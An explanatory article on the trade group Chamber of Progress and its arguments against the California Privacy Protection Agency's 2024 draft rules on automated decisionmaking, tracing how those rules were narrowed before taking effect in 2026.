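# Chamber of Progress and California's rules on automated decisionmaking

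## The trade group, the privacy agency and the broad draft, 2020 to November 2024

Chamber of Progress is an American trade group that lobbies on technology policy and is funded by technology companies. It was one of many business groups that objected when California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, set out to regulate automated decisionmaking, the use of software to decide, or help decide, things like who gets a loan, a job or an apartment. The draft that the agency released for formal comment in November 2024 went well beyond such decisions, into advertising and the training of software. The rules it adopted in 2025 are much narrower.

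Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, incorporated Chamber of Progress in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it the following March. Its funders have included Amazon, Apple, Meta and Uber, and it does not disclose how much they give. In its National Law Review profile, the group describes itself as "center-left" and writes that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called it an astroturf group, meaning a business campaign presented as a grassroots one. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen made much the same charge. Both accounts can be true, since a group may deny its funders a formal vote and still depend on their money.

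Chamber of Progress is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), though the names are sometimes confused. Those groups' arguments about California's rules are not evidence of what Chamber of Progress argued.

### The privacy law and the clause on automated decisions

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) passed in 2018 and took effect in 2020. It gave people the right to know what personal information a business holds about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency* describes the law as the result of a bargain in which the sponsors of a rival ballot measure withdrew it and the state Attorney General became the law's only enforcer and rule-writer. The same sponsors later went back to the ballot with Proposition 24, which CalChamber regards as undoing the deal. Voters approved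 it on 3 November 2020, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1194* (2023).

Proposition 24 added rights, including a right to correct inaccurate information, and created the agency, now also called CalPrivacy. The agency took over the power to write rules in 2022 and finished its first set in March 2023, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Under the thresholds in that notice, the law applies to a business that has more than $27.95 million in yearly revenue, or buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. "Consumer" here also includes employees, job applicants and students.

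Opponents later argued that the agency had exceeded its powers, and that argument turns on one clause of section 1798.185 of the Civil Code, which the California Privacy Protection Agency reprinted at the head of an early draft. The clause tells the agency to write rules "governing access and opt-out rights" where a business makes "use of automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". A business that answers an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved in those decisionmaking processes" and describe the likely outcome. (The clause was paragraph (a)(16) in the early drafts and is (a)(15) in the later ones.)

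The statute does not define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), as the National Law Review pointed out in a commentary on the agency's draft. It does define profiling, as automated processing of personal information to analyze or predict things like a person's work performance, health or preferences. The clause mentions neither advertising nor the training of software. The phrase "including profiling" could be read broadly to cover nearly any system that sorts people by their data, including advertising systems. But the word "decisionmaking" could also be read to limit the clause to systems that make decisions about people, and picking an advertisement hardly seems to be such a decision.

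### From the first draft to the formal notice

The agency had asked for comments well before it had draft rules. It received more than 75 submissions after its first call, in autumn 2021, and more than 50, running to over 1,000 pages, after its second, in early 2023, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024).

The first draft of the ADMT rules appeared in late 2023. Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* reported that its definition covered any system, software or process that used computation, in whole or in part, to make or execute a decision "or facilitate human decisionmaking". That last phrase is very broad, because almost any office software facilitates somebody's decision. Even Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that welcomed the draft, called the definition "pretty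 broad". The draft tied some duties to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", such as the denial of a loan.

Staff brought a revised draft, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, to the board's meeting of 8 March 2024. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) marked it as a text for discussion, with formal rulemaking still to come. The draft already had much of the structure of the November version. It counted advertising based on what people did within a business's own websites and apps as behavioral advertising. An agency fact sheet listed the situations in which a business could refuse an opt-out, but none for behavioral advertising or training.

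Nearly 400 people attended the three public sessions the agency held on the drafts in May. In July the agency gave the board preliminary cost figures, because California requires a full economic assessment of any regulation whose first-year costs and benefits together exceed $50 million (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Economic Assessment*, 2024). In October the board received a further version of the whole package, the agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024).

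On 8 November 2024 the board voted 4 to 1 to send the package to formal rulemaking, the stage at which the agency must collect and answer public comments before it adopts anything. Alston Privacy gives the date, and Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* gives the vote. The dissenter, Alastair Mactaggart, thought the definition of ADMT was too broad. He also warned that if every covered use of ADMT required a risk assessment, the paperwork would overwhelm the agency and make enforcement ineffective. Several industry representatives at the meeting raised similar concerns.

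The formal notice followed on 22 November, with comments due by 14 January 2025. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for CCPA Regulations*, the text had changed little since July.

### What the November 2024 draft required

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT as any technology that runs personal information through a computation in order to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The word "substantially" was the main retreat from 2023. It meant that a person used the output as "a key factor" in deciding, for example by relying mainly on a computed score. A business could not escape the rules, then, just by having an employee sign off on the result. (The final rules dropped this limb and cover only technology that replaces or substantially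 replaces human decisionmaking.)

The definition excluded spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools unless a business used them to do one of those three things. In the agency's examples, an employer would be using ADMT if it ran a regression in a spreadsheet on its best managers' data and then promoted junior staff who shared those managers' traits, but not if a manager used a spreadsheet to total scores from human reviewers.

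Using ADMT created duties for a business only if the use was one of three kinds that the California Privacy Protection Agency listed.

The first was a significant decision, meaning one that gives or denies a person access to lending or other financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice services such as bail bonds, employment or contract work, health care, or essential goods such as groceries and fuel. Employment included promotion, pay and the assignment of work as well as hiring and firing. One of the agency's examples was a rideshare company that uses software to allocate rides and set drivers' fares and bonuses. Uber and Lyft have both funded Chamber of Progress.

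The draft also covered extensive profiling, even if it led to no decision. This included the systematic observation of people as workers, students or applicants, and of publicly accessible places, such as a grocery chain following shoppers through its stores by their phones' Wi-Fi signals. It also included profiling for behavioral advertising, defined as broadly as in March. An online shop that chose which of its own products to advertise to a customer based on the customer's past purchases there would have had to comply. The draft did not cover advertising based only on the current visit, provided that the business did not build a profile from it or pass anything to a third party.

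The last activity the draft covered was using personal information to train ADMT that was "capable of being used" for a significant decision, to establish someone's identity, to identify or profile people by their bodies, or to generate a deepfake. A developer with no plan to use a system for hiring would still have come under the rules if the system could be used for that purpose.

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed text, a business with a covered use first had to give people a pre-use notice. The notice had to appear prominently before the processing began and state the specific purpose in plain language ("to improve our services" was not specific enough). It had to explain how to opt out and how to request access. It also had to describe the system's logic, the main parameters that affected its output, how the business planned to use that output and what part a human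 would play. The business could put these last details behind a link, and could omit them if it used the data only for training.

A business could not use the system on anyone who opted out in response to the notice. If the request came later, the California Privacy Protection Agency gave the business at most 15 business days to stop. The business could then neither use nor keep the personal information the system had already processed, and it had to tell its contractors to do the same. It had to wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider. A cookie banner alone did not count as a way of opting out.

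For many employers and lenders, the exceptions would have mattered more than the rule. A business could refuse an opt-out from a significant decision if it let the person appeal to a qualified human with the authority to overturn the result. It could also refuse if it needed the technology for security, fraud prevention or physical safety and used it only for that. For hiring, admissions, the assignment of work, pay, and the profiling of workers and students, it could refuse if the technology was necessary for that one purpose and the business had checked that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. The table shows how these exceptions fitted together in the California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed text.

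| Use of ADMT | Grounds for refusing an opt-out | Access right |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Human appeal; security, fraud and safety; evaluated tools for hiring, admissions, work assignment and pay | Yes |
| Profiling of workers, students and applicants | Security, fraud and safety; evaluated tools | Yes |
| Profiling in public places | Security, fraud and safety | Yes |
| Behavioral advertising | None | Yes |
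| Training | None | No |

Somewhat oddly, a bank that used an algorithm to deny someone a loan could have refused that person's opt-out by offering an appeal, while a shop advertising its own shoes would have had to honor every opt-out. The security exception also didn't cover training, so a company building a face-recognition tool to catch fraud would have had to let people withdraw their photographs from the training data.

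The access right let a person ask a business about a decision after it was made. The California Privacy Protection Agency required the business to explain plainly the system's purpose, its output about that person, the part the output and any human played in the decision, and how the system's logic and main parameters applied to the person. After certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal, a pay cut or the denial of a loan or housing, the business had to notify the person of this right within 15 business days. A rejected job applicant could also ask for the explanation, but the business did not have to send this notice.

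Risk assessments were a separate obligation with a longer list of triggers. The California Privacy Protection Agency required one for selling or sharing personal information, for most processing of sensitive information, for significant decisions and extensive profiling by ADMT, and for training. Training included artificial intelligence generally, including systems that could be used to operate large language models. Before starting, the business had to document its purpose, the minimum information it needed, the benefits (with the expected profit, where possible), the harms to privacy and its safeguards. It could not go ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits to everyone concerned. It had to review each assessment at least every three years and send the agency a short version, with an executive's certification, in yearly filings. The agency or the Attorney General could demand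 the full document on ten business days' notice.

### What the agency expected it to cost

The agency's estimate was $3.5 billion. That figure covers the direct cost to businesses in the first year, which the economists modeled as 2027, and it covers the whole package rather than the ADMT rules alone. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, divided it as follows:

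| Part of the package | First-year direct cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| ADMT rules | $835 million |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

The automated decisionmaking (ADMT) rules made up about a quarter of the total cost, and cybersecurity audits made up more than half. Costs then fell steeply. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated the total cost over ten years at $9.725 billion, with 52,326 businesses affected.

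The ADMT figure rests on thin evidence, as Behnke and colleagues more or less acknowledged. They assumed that compliance would take four to six hours a day for 60 working days at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour, or between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. They did not know how many businesses used ADMT in ways the rules would cover, so they calculated the total for 25, 50 and 100 percent of businesses subject to the CCPA and averaged the results. The California Privacy Protection Agency reported that the range behind the average was $358 million to $1.4 billion.

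The economists estimated benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. All of these benefits came from an expected fall in cybercrime, which they attributed to the audits and risk assessments. They found no data to estimate the benefits of the ADMT rules, so those rules had a cost figure but no benefit figure to compare it with. The California Privacy Protection Agency described the ADMT rules' benefits without numbers, as more transparency, more control for consumers, and less discrimination in hiring and services.

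The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews such assessments, generally accepted the method but questioned the forecasts for the wider economy, including a nearly 36 percent rise in statewide investment by 2036. In its reply, the California Privacy Protection Agency corrected a table of tax revenues and conceded that it had "optimistically" assumed businesses would reinvest their savings in California, but neither point affected the $3.5 billion figure.

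The California Privacy Protection Agency had also considered a lighter version of the ADMT rules. It estimated that this version would lower the first-year cost range only to between $286 million and $1.1 billion, and rejected it as less effective.

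## What Chamber of Progress told the agency, and the replies, November 2024 to June 2025

Chamber of Progress argued against the draft in two short speeches and one joint letter. Robert Singleton, its senior director of policy for California and the western states, gave both speeches. He first spoke at the board meeting of 8 November 2024, transcribed in CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024). He spoke again on 14 January 2025 at the first of two public hearings, transcribed in CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2025).

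The joint letter is dated 13 January. CPPA (2025) published it with 39 names, including Chamber of Progress and mostly belonging to local chambers of commerce and trade associations. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group sent it in, according to an email that CPPA (2025) also published. Chamber of Progress therefore endorsed the letter's arguments but may not have written any of them.

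The November speech came two weeks before the formal notice, so the agency had no duty to answer it. The January speech counted as a formal comment. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, said at the hearing that oral and written comments had equal standing and that the agency would answer both in its final statement of reasons, the document that explains a finished rule.

Because of the wildfires in Southern California, the agency extended the comment deadline to 19 February and held a second hearing that day. Singleton is not on the list of speakers in CPPA's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) for either that hearing or the board meeting of 1 May, though speakers did not have to give their names. No separate written comment by the group has been found in either round, but one could still be in the agency's long comment files.

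| Date | Occasion | Chamber of Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Board meeting, before formal rulemaking | Spoke |
| 13 January 2025 | First coalition letter | Signed |
| 14 January 2025 | First public hearing | Spoke |
| 19 February 2025 | Second hearing | Not on the list of speakers |
| 19 February 2025 | Second coalition letter | Did not sign |
| 9 May to 2 June 2025 | Comments on the revised draft | No trace found |

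The second round drew 70 commenters and more than 575 pages, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. By then the board had dropped the opt-outs from advertising and training, Singleton's main targets, so the group may have had less to object to.

### Breadth

In November Singleton objected that the draft "could create opt-out rights where AI is not actually making decisions". That is accurate for extensive profiling and the training of software, which the draft covered even if no decision about anyone followed. The objection doesn't fit the rules on loans, jobs and housing, which applied only if the software made the decision or was a key factor in it.

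Neither speech contained a separate argument against those rules, although Singleton asked the agency to set aside the whole ADMT proposal. He didn't mention the assignment of work or drivers' pay, which would have concerned Uber, one of the group's funders. The January letter went a little further toward accepting such rules. Its signatories complained that the draft treated advertising "as though it is on par with hiring and mortgage loan decisions" and asked the agency to focus on decisions with legal or similar effects.

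Unlike Singleton, other critics attacked the definition of ADMT itself. Travis Frazier of the Association of National Advertisers told the board in November that the definition would cover practically all automated processing. NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, warned in Lilly's *NetChoice Comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency* that the rules could reach everyday tools like spreadsheets. This was only partly right, because the draft excluded spreadsheets unless a business used one to do the deciding.

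Keir Lamont of the Future Privacy Forum, a privacy nonprofit, made a milder criticism at the February hearing. He welcomed the change from "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate" but found the term "key factor" vague and wanted examples. His thanks for the change are hard to reconcile with the January letter, whose signatories wrote that the agency "has not taken on board any of the feedback provided".

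Labor groups thought the definition was already too narrow. Annette Bernhardt, who directs a technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, spoke shortly after Singleton on 14 January and asked the agency to expand it because employers vary so much in how, and how much, they rely on these systems. A worker will usually have no way of knowing whether a manager followed a score without question or barely looked at it. Ivan Fernandez of the California Labor Federation made the same request. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, likewise started from the high-stakes decisions that people make with the help of software.

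After the board narrowed the definition further, supporters of stronger rules objected that employers could now avoid the rules by calling a tool merely advisory, LAist reported. This is a good argument for covering software that advises managers, but it does not address Singleton's complaint about advertising and training, where there may be no manager and no decision.

### Advertising

Singleton argued in November that online marketplaces use profiles of their customers to choose which products to show them, and that this lets small businesses reach people who would otherwise never find their goods. In January he argued more broadly that advertising keeps prices low because it pays for free services, and that companies would switch to subscriptions if they had less advertising revenue.

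He was right about what the draft covered. It let people opt out of a business's advertising to its own customers and gave the business no ground for refusing. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech, Advertisers Fight California Privacy Rule Proposal* (2025) reported that the rules would upend the advertising models of Google and Meta, which has funded Chamber of Progress.

The predicted effect on prices is much less certain. A business could still have shown people who opted out advertisements based on their current visit. The lost revenue would have depended on how many people opted out and how much less those advertisements earned, and Singleton gave no estimate of either. Ryan Allain of the California Retailers Association had told the board in November that the agency had not considered the lost revenue.

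Many small sellers, however, fall below the CCPA's thresholds, so they would have had no duties of their own and would have felt the rules' effect through the marketplace. At the February hearing, two small-business owners who did not speak for Chamber of Progress feared that the rules would apply to them directly. Jeff Bond, a home inspector, and Jarick Sobie, co-owner of a chain of 13 shoe stores, both expected this to happen once their websites had 100,000 hits a year. But the law counts the people or households whose personal information a business buys, sells or shares, not website hits. A site could still reach the threshold by passing its visitors' data to advertising networks.

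Both owners also thought that pop-up notices would drive customers away. The January letter made the same argument at length. It predicted one pop-up about ADMT and another about advertising, on top of the existing ones for cookies and promotional messages, and argued that each new notice makes people less likely to read any of them. Singleton did not make this argument in either speech.

Consumer groups wanted to keep the advertising opt-out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) said removing it weakened the draft, and Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency in June to restore it. The simplest reply to Singleton is that anyone who liked relevant advertisements could have kept them by doing nothing. That reply is weaker against his January argument, because if enough people opted out of the advertising that pays for a free service, even those who hadn't opted out might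 lose it.

### Training

In November Singleton argued that training software is not risky in itself. He said that companies often train models for internal use, to test and improve their products, and that customers never deal with these models directly. In January he said he saw no obvious reason for extra obligations on training, and that no other jurisdiction in the country required such rigorous assessments of it.

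The draft covered less of this than he implied. It applied to training only if the resulting system was capable of certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or making deepfakes. It would not have covered a model that only forecasts how much stock a warehouse needs. But "capable of being used" can be read broadly, and a general-purpose language model can sort job applications even if its developer never meant it to. Lamont made this criticism too, saying an organization could hardly account for every possible use by third parties. He also thought a company might read the opt-out as requiring it to retrain existing models whenever someone objected later.

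Singleton argued that the opt-out would reduce privacy because a developer would have to process more personal information to find a person in the training data before leaving them out. But a company that files its data by customer account can already identify the records of people who opt out and remove them before training starts. The CCPA also does not treat properly de-identified data as personal information. The problem would therefore mainly arise with data that no longer carries names but could still be linked to people.

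Other groups raised a stronger objection. Naomi Padron of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the board in November that developing fraud-detection tools may require real customer data. The Bank Policy Institute, in a comment CPPA published in the same file as the January letter, added that fraudsters would have the most reason to opt out. If they did, the models would have fewer examples of the behavior they are supposed to catch. The draft's security exception did not resolve this problem because it did not cover training.

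Rin Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took the opposite view of training at the November meeting. She said companies repurpose Californians' personal data every day to train these systems, and praised the agency for offering people "basic transparency and recourse". She and Singleton disagreed about where the harm lies. Regulating training can wait until someone uses the system if the harm lies in what the finished system does to people. But if the harm is using people's data for a purpose they never agreed to, it happens during training, and opting out of a later decision comes too late to prevent it.

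### Cost

Singleton told the board in November that the proposal to regulate automated decisionmaking tools would cost California businesses more than $3 billion, and he called that estimate conservative. The agency's own estimate was roughly the same, but it covered the whole package of rules, including the cybersecurity audits. The automated decisionmaking rules accounted for $835 million of it, so he overstated their cost about fourfold. He did not repeat the figure in January.

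The signatories of the January letter more carefully attributed the $3.5 billion to the regulations as a whole. They also quoted the agency's economists as expecting job losses to peak at 126,000 in 2030 and state revenue losses to peak at $2.8 billion in 2028. They mentioned the savings the economists expected later but dismissed them, saying such savings rarely materialize.

The February letter, which Chamber of Progress did not sign, contained far larger claims. CalChamber (2025) and its co-signers put the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. They reasonably pointed out that the $3.5 billion figure left out businesses based in other states. But they also wrote that an estimate of about 100,000 lost jobs was probably too low "by orders of magnitude". An estimate two orders of magnitude higher would be ten million jobs, more than half of all jobs in California.

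Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association argued to the board in November that delay also does harm, and that workers and patients bear it. She said hospitals feed the output of clinical software into the systems that manage their staff, which can lead to heavier workloads and dangerous understaffing. She wanted employers and developers to prove their tools safe before using them, which goes well beyond anything in the draft. Comsti gave no figures for these harms, and the agency's economists had none for the benefits of the ADMT rules either.

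### Legal authority

In both speeches Singleton said that the legislature had directed the agency to write privacy rules and that the draft went beyond that. In November he called the draft "tantamount to legislating AI in California" and pointed out that legislators had considered a similar policy that year but had not adopted it.

This is wrong as a statement about ADMT in general. Voters issued the directive through Proposition 24, and it expressly covers automated decisionmaking. The failure of a later bill could not repeal it. That failure is somewhat relevant to how broadly the agency should interpret "profiling", since a broad reading would let it impose by regulation what legislators had just declined to enact.

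Singleton claimed in January that "regulating advertising at all" went far beyond the agency's authority. That is too broad, because the CCPA lets people stop businesses from sharing their data for cross-context behavioral advertising, which is based on what they do across different companies' sites. CCIA made a narrower and better argument in a written comment that CPPA published. It accepted that the law covers this kind of advertising but objected to extending the rules to a business's advertising to its own customers. It also argued that showing someone an advertisement is not making a decision about them, which ties the objection to the word "decisionmaking" in the statute.

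Singleton made one textual argument of his own, that the agency had a mandate to exclude personal information people provide to services they intentionally interact with. His wording echoes the CCPA's definition of cross-context advertising, which leaves out a person's activity on the site or service they are intentionally using. That definition limits the right to stop data sharing, but it does not exempt a business's own customer data from the law, since people can already ask the business to disclose, correct or delete that data.

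A separate clause directs the agency to require risk assessments, as one of the February comments published in CPPA (2025) pointed out. The clause applies when a business's use of personal information presents a significant risk to privacy or security. Singleton's remark that training is not a high-risk activity therefore has more legal weight than he claimed. If he was right, the agency had weak grounds for requiring an assessment.

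Worker advocates read the statute the opposite way. Bernhardt asked the agency to "restore" a meaningful opt-out from consequential systems, in line with the language and purpose of the CCPA. In her view, the draft's exceptions gave employers too many ways to refuse an opt-out. The statute's text supports her at least as well as it supports Singleton, because it mentions opt-out rights and none of those exceptions. In CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to the second round of comments, the agency answered a complaint about overbroad definitions by saying that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the CCPA.

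### How the group's case compared with others

Other technology and business groups made most of the same points as Singleton. On the morning of Singleton's first speech, Padron had already told the board that the draft exceeded the agency's authority, restricted businesses' advertising to their own customers and would hinder software development. NetChoice made similar points about authority, advertising and small businesses in *Proposed Regulations on CCPA Updates* (Lilly, 2025), filed on the day of Singleton's second speech. In its February letter, CalChamber questioned whether the agency could create a legal category called "behavioral advertising," since the CCPA has no category by that name.

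Padron used fraud detection as her example of training. She also appealed to the history of the CCPA, which she described as an agreement that businesses could keep using their own customers' data to improve their products. Singleton argued that an opt-out would itself require more processing of personal data. He also appealed to the price of online services, and his warning about subscriptions did not appear in Padron's remarks or in either coalition letter.

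The groups also asked for different things. Singleton wanted the agency to drop the proposal. So did the signatories of the January letter, who wanted it to work with the governor and the legislature instead. CalChamber's coalition asked the agency in February to narrow the rules significantly. CCIA, which signed the February letter, had offered in November to help refine the wording, and it was still sending the agency targeted recommendations in May (CCIA 2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Restaurant Association signed both letters, asking for withdrawal in January and for narrower rules in February.

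## How the rules were narrowed, and where they stand, November 2024 to December 2026

The draft also had critics on the board. Alastair Mactaggart, who had sponsored Proposition 24, called the draft massively broad and cast the only vote against it on 8 November 2024. Another member, Vinhcent Le, agreed to some narrowing but voted to go ahead. Their positions were closer than their votes, since the agency can still rewrite a draft during formal rulemaking if it puts the changes out for comment.

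In February 2025, 18 state legislators signed a letter to the agency that CalChamber had drafted, so it is weak evidence that they had reached CalChamber's view independently. Governor Gavin Newsom sent his own letter on 23 April. StateScoop reported that Newsom and industry groups urged the board not to regulate the AI market too heavily. The governor could not order the board to change the draft, but he appoints two of its five members, and legislative leaders appoint two more.

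The agency published a much narrower text on 9 May, sixteen days after Newsom's letter. Two board members had been open to narrower rules since November, and the agency had received a large volume of comments by then, so it isn't clear from the dates alone what led the board to narrow the rules.

StateScoop wrote that the lobbying led the agency to remove every reference to "artificial intelligence". In its replies to the second round of comments, the CPPA instead said that it had used its discretion to simplify the rules, and that they apply to AI whether or not they name it. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed, and the definition of ADMT supports it, because it includes any technology that uses computation on personal information to replace human decisionmaking. Removing the term had more effect on the provisions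 on training, which had covered AI in general in the draft.

The second round of comments led to no substantive changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The board voted 5 to 0 on 24 July to adopt the May text, according to Faegre Drinker. The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new state regulations, approved it on 22 September in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on ADMT.

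### What changed between the draft and the final text

The final column below follows CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

| Provision | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or is a key factor in it | Technology that replaces human decisionmaking, or whose output a business uses to decide without human involvement |
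| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment and contract work, health care, essential goods | Finance, housing, education, employment and contract work, health care |
| Behavioral advertising | Notice, access right and an opt-out with no exceptions, even for a business's own customers | No ADMT duties; advertising is expressly not a significant decision |
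| Training | Notice and opt-out if the system was capable of certain uses | No notice or opt-out; a risk assessment if the business intends certain uses |
| Grounds for refusing an opt-out | Human appeal; security, fraud and safety; necessary and evaluated tools for hiring, admissions, work assignment and pay | Human appeal; tools for hiring, admissions, work assignment and pay that work and do not unlawfully discriminate |
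| Risk assessments | Also required for extensive profiling, including behavioral advertising, and for much AI training; short versions filed with the agency | Narrower triggers for profiling and training; only summary information filed with the agency |

CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains each change, repeatedly saying that a change will "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". For the definition of ADMT and the limit to significant decisions, the agency also cited comments asking it to follow other jurisdictions more closely. In the notice published with the May text, CPPA had added Colorado's privacy rules and the California Civil Rights Council's proposed employment rules to the materials it relied on.

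The agency did not cite a lack of legal authority for any of the ADMT changes. It also wrote that it might use future rulemakings to revisit the definition of ADMT, the list of significant decisions and the restriction of the rules to those decisions. The provisions on advertising and training could therefore, in theory, return.

Some changes went against businesses. The CPPA deleted the exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, explaining that it had meant it only for profiling at work, in education and in public places. It noted that a business can still offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out, or reject a request that it believes to be fraudulent. Businesses must now also explain in the pre-use notice how they will make decisions about people who opt out, as commenters had suggested.

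A business may now put the pre-use notice inside the general privacy notice it already gives when it collects personal information. This partly answers the January coalition letter's complaint about ever more pop-ups. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their notices and explanations. They also no longer have to tell people about the access right after an adverse decision, such as a dismissal or the denial of a loan, so a person who missed the pre-use notice may never learn that they have this right.

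CPPA's draft had covered the assignment of work to anyone, including contract drivers. The final text covers the assignment of work only for employees, but it covers pay for both employees and independent contractors. A ride-hailing company whose drivers are contractors can therefore allocate rides by algorithm outside the ADMT rules. If software alone sets the drivers' fares and bonuses, the company must still give them a notice and, on request, an explanation. It may not have to offer them an opt-out, because the exception for work assignment and pay could apply.

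For training, CPPA replaced "capable of being used" with a test of intent, as commenters had asked. But its definition of intent includes permitting others to use a system in a covered way, or advertising that use. A developer that built a general-purpose model for other reasons, and lets customers use it to reject job applicants automatically, may still have to do a risk assessment. The ADMT rules would not require it to let people withdraw their data from training.

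The risk assessment requirements became less strict. The draft barred a business from processing personal information if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final text instead restates the statute, in which restricting or prohibiting such processing is the "goal" of an assessment. The business files the number of assessments it has done, the types of information involved and an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can still demand the full reports, now with 30 calendar days' notice instead of ten business days'.

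### Screening job applicants

Under the November 2024 draft, an employer whose software scored each job application from 0 to 100 was using ADMT if a recruiter relied mainly on the score, even if the recruiter made the final decision. The employer had to give applicants a notice, an explanation on request and, unless an exception applied, a way to opt out. It also had to carry out a risk assessment.

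Under the final rules, the employer's duties depend almost entirely on what the recruiter does. If the software rejects everyone who scores below 60 and nobody reads those applications, the employer is using ADMT and must still provide the notice and explanation and conduct the risk assessment. It can refuse an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

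Now suppose a recruiter reads every application alongside its score. For this to count as human involvement, CPPA requires the recruiter to know how to interpret the score, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. If the recruiter meets all three conditions, the software is not ADMT, and the applicant has no right under these rules to a notice, an opt-out or an explanation, even if the recruiter agrees with the score nearly every time.

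The text is somewhat stricter than critics suggested when they said that slight human involvement could take a system outside the rules. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without looking at the applications does not meet the conditions for human involvement. A recruiter who reads only the fifty highest-scoring applications apparently doesn't meet them either, because the software alone has rejected the rest.

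But the rules set no minimum for how long or how carefully the recruiter must look, and the employer is the first to judge whether its recruiters do enough. If it decides that they do, it sends no notice, and a rejected applicant may never find out that software scored them. The critics' objection is therefore strongest on enforcement. The agency would usually need a complaint or an investigation to discover that a review was a formality, and the people best placed to complain may not know they have a reason to.

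Under the draft, the exception for hiring tools applied only if the employer had evaluated the software and had adopted policies and training to keep it accurate and fair. The final rules require only that the software work and not unlawfully discriminate. This is in principle a harder test, because an employer that tested its software carefully but reached the wrong conclusion would now fail it, although an employer that never tests is less likely to discover a problem. CPPA also no longer requires a business to identify such policies and training in its risk assessment, and instead treats them as safeguards the business may consider there.

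### Recommending products to a shop's own customers

The draft would have required an online bookshop that recommends titles based on a customer's past purchases to give notice, conduct a risk assessment and honor every opt-out request. According to the CPPA's transcript of the November 2024 meeting, Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance compared this to asking a shopkeeper not to make recommendations. The comparison was exaggerated, because the shopkeeper could have kept recommending books to everyone who did not object, but it does convey how ordinary the practice is.

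The final rules give the bookshop no ADMT duties. Advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision, and selling a book was never on the list of significant decisions. A grocer would have no ADMT duties either, because the agency removed essential goods from the list.

The bookshop may still need a risk assessment if it does more than recommend. The CPPA requires one for selling or sharing personal information, for example if the shop passes customers' browsing data to an advertising network so that it can show them its advertisements on other sites. Customers can already opt out of that under the CCPA. A pharmacy would also need an assessment if it used customers' health information to choose its recommendations. The same applies if it used automated processing to infer customers' health or interests from their visits to its stores, because pharmacies are on the agency's list of sensitive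 locations.

The change was large for recommendations but small for cross-site advertising. The CPPA estimated that dropping behavioral advertising as a trigger reduced the number of businesses that need a risk assessment by only 2 percent. This is probably because most businesses that target advertising also sell or share data, or need an assessment for some other reason.

### What the final rules cost, and why the figures differ

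Published estimates run from hundreds of millions of dollars to nearly $10 billion. Most of them are compatible, because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | First year | Whole package, November 2024 draft |
| $9.725 billion | Ten years | Whole package, November 2024 draft |
| $4.835 billion | Ten years | Whole package, final rules |
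| $835 million | First year | ADMT rules, November 2024 draft |
| $448 million | Ten years | ADMT rules, final text |

Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, compared the narrower rules' ten-year cost of about $4.8 billion with about $10 billion for the earlier version, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Comparing the new $4.8 billion with the old $3.5 billion, which is not a ten-year total, would wrongly suggest that the narrower rules cost more.

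The estimated total halved partly because the rules' scope was narrowed, the explanation Davis Wright Tremaine gave. CPPA also changed an assumption about cybersecurity audits. It had originally expected audits to take 30 percent fewer hours at businesses that already followed a recognized security framework. It later applied that reduction to every business, reasoning that existing law requires reasonable security from all of them, so all should already be following such a framework. This lowered the estimate without removing any duty. The agency separately cut its estimate of audit hours by 25 percent because the final rules require less documentation.

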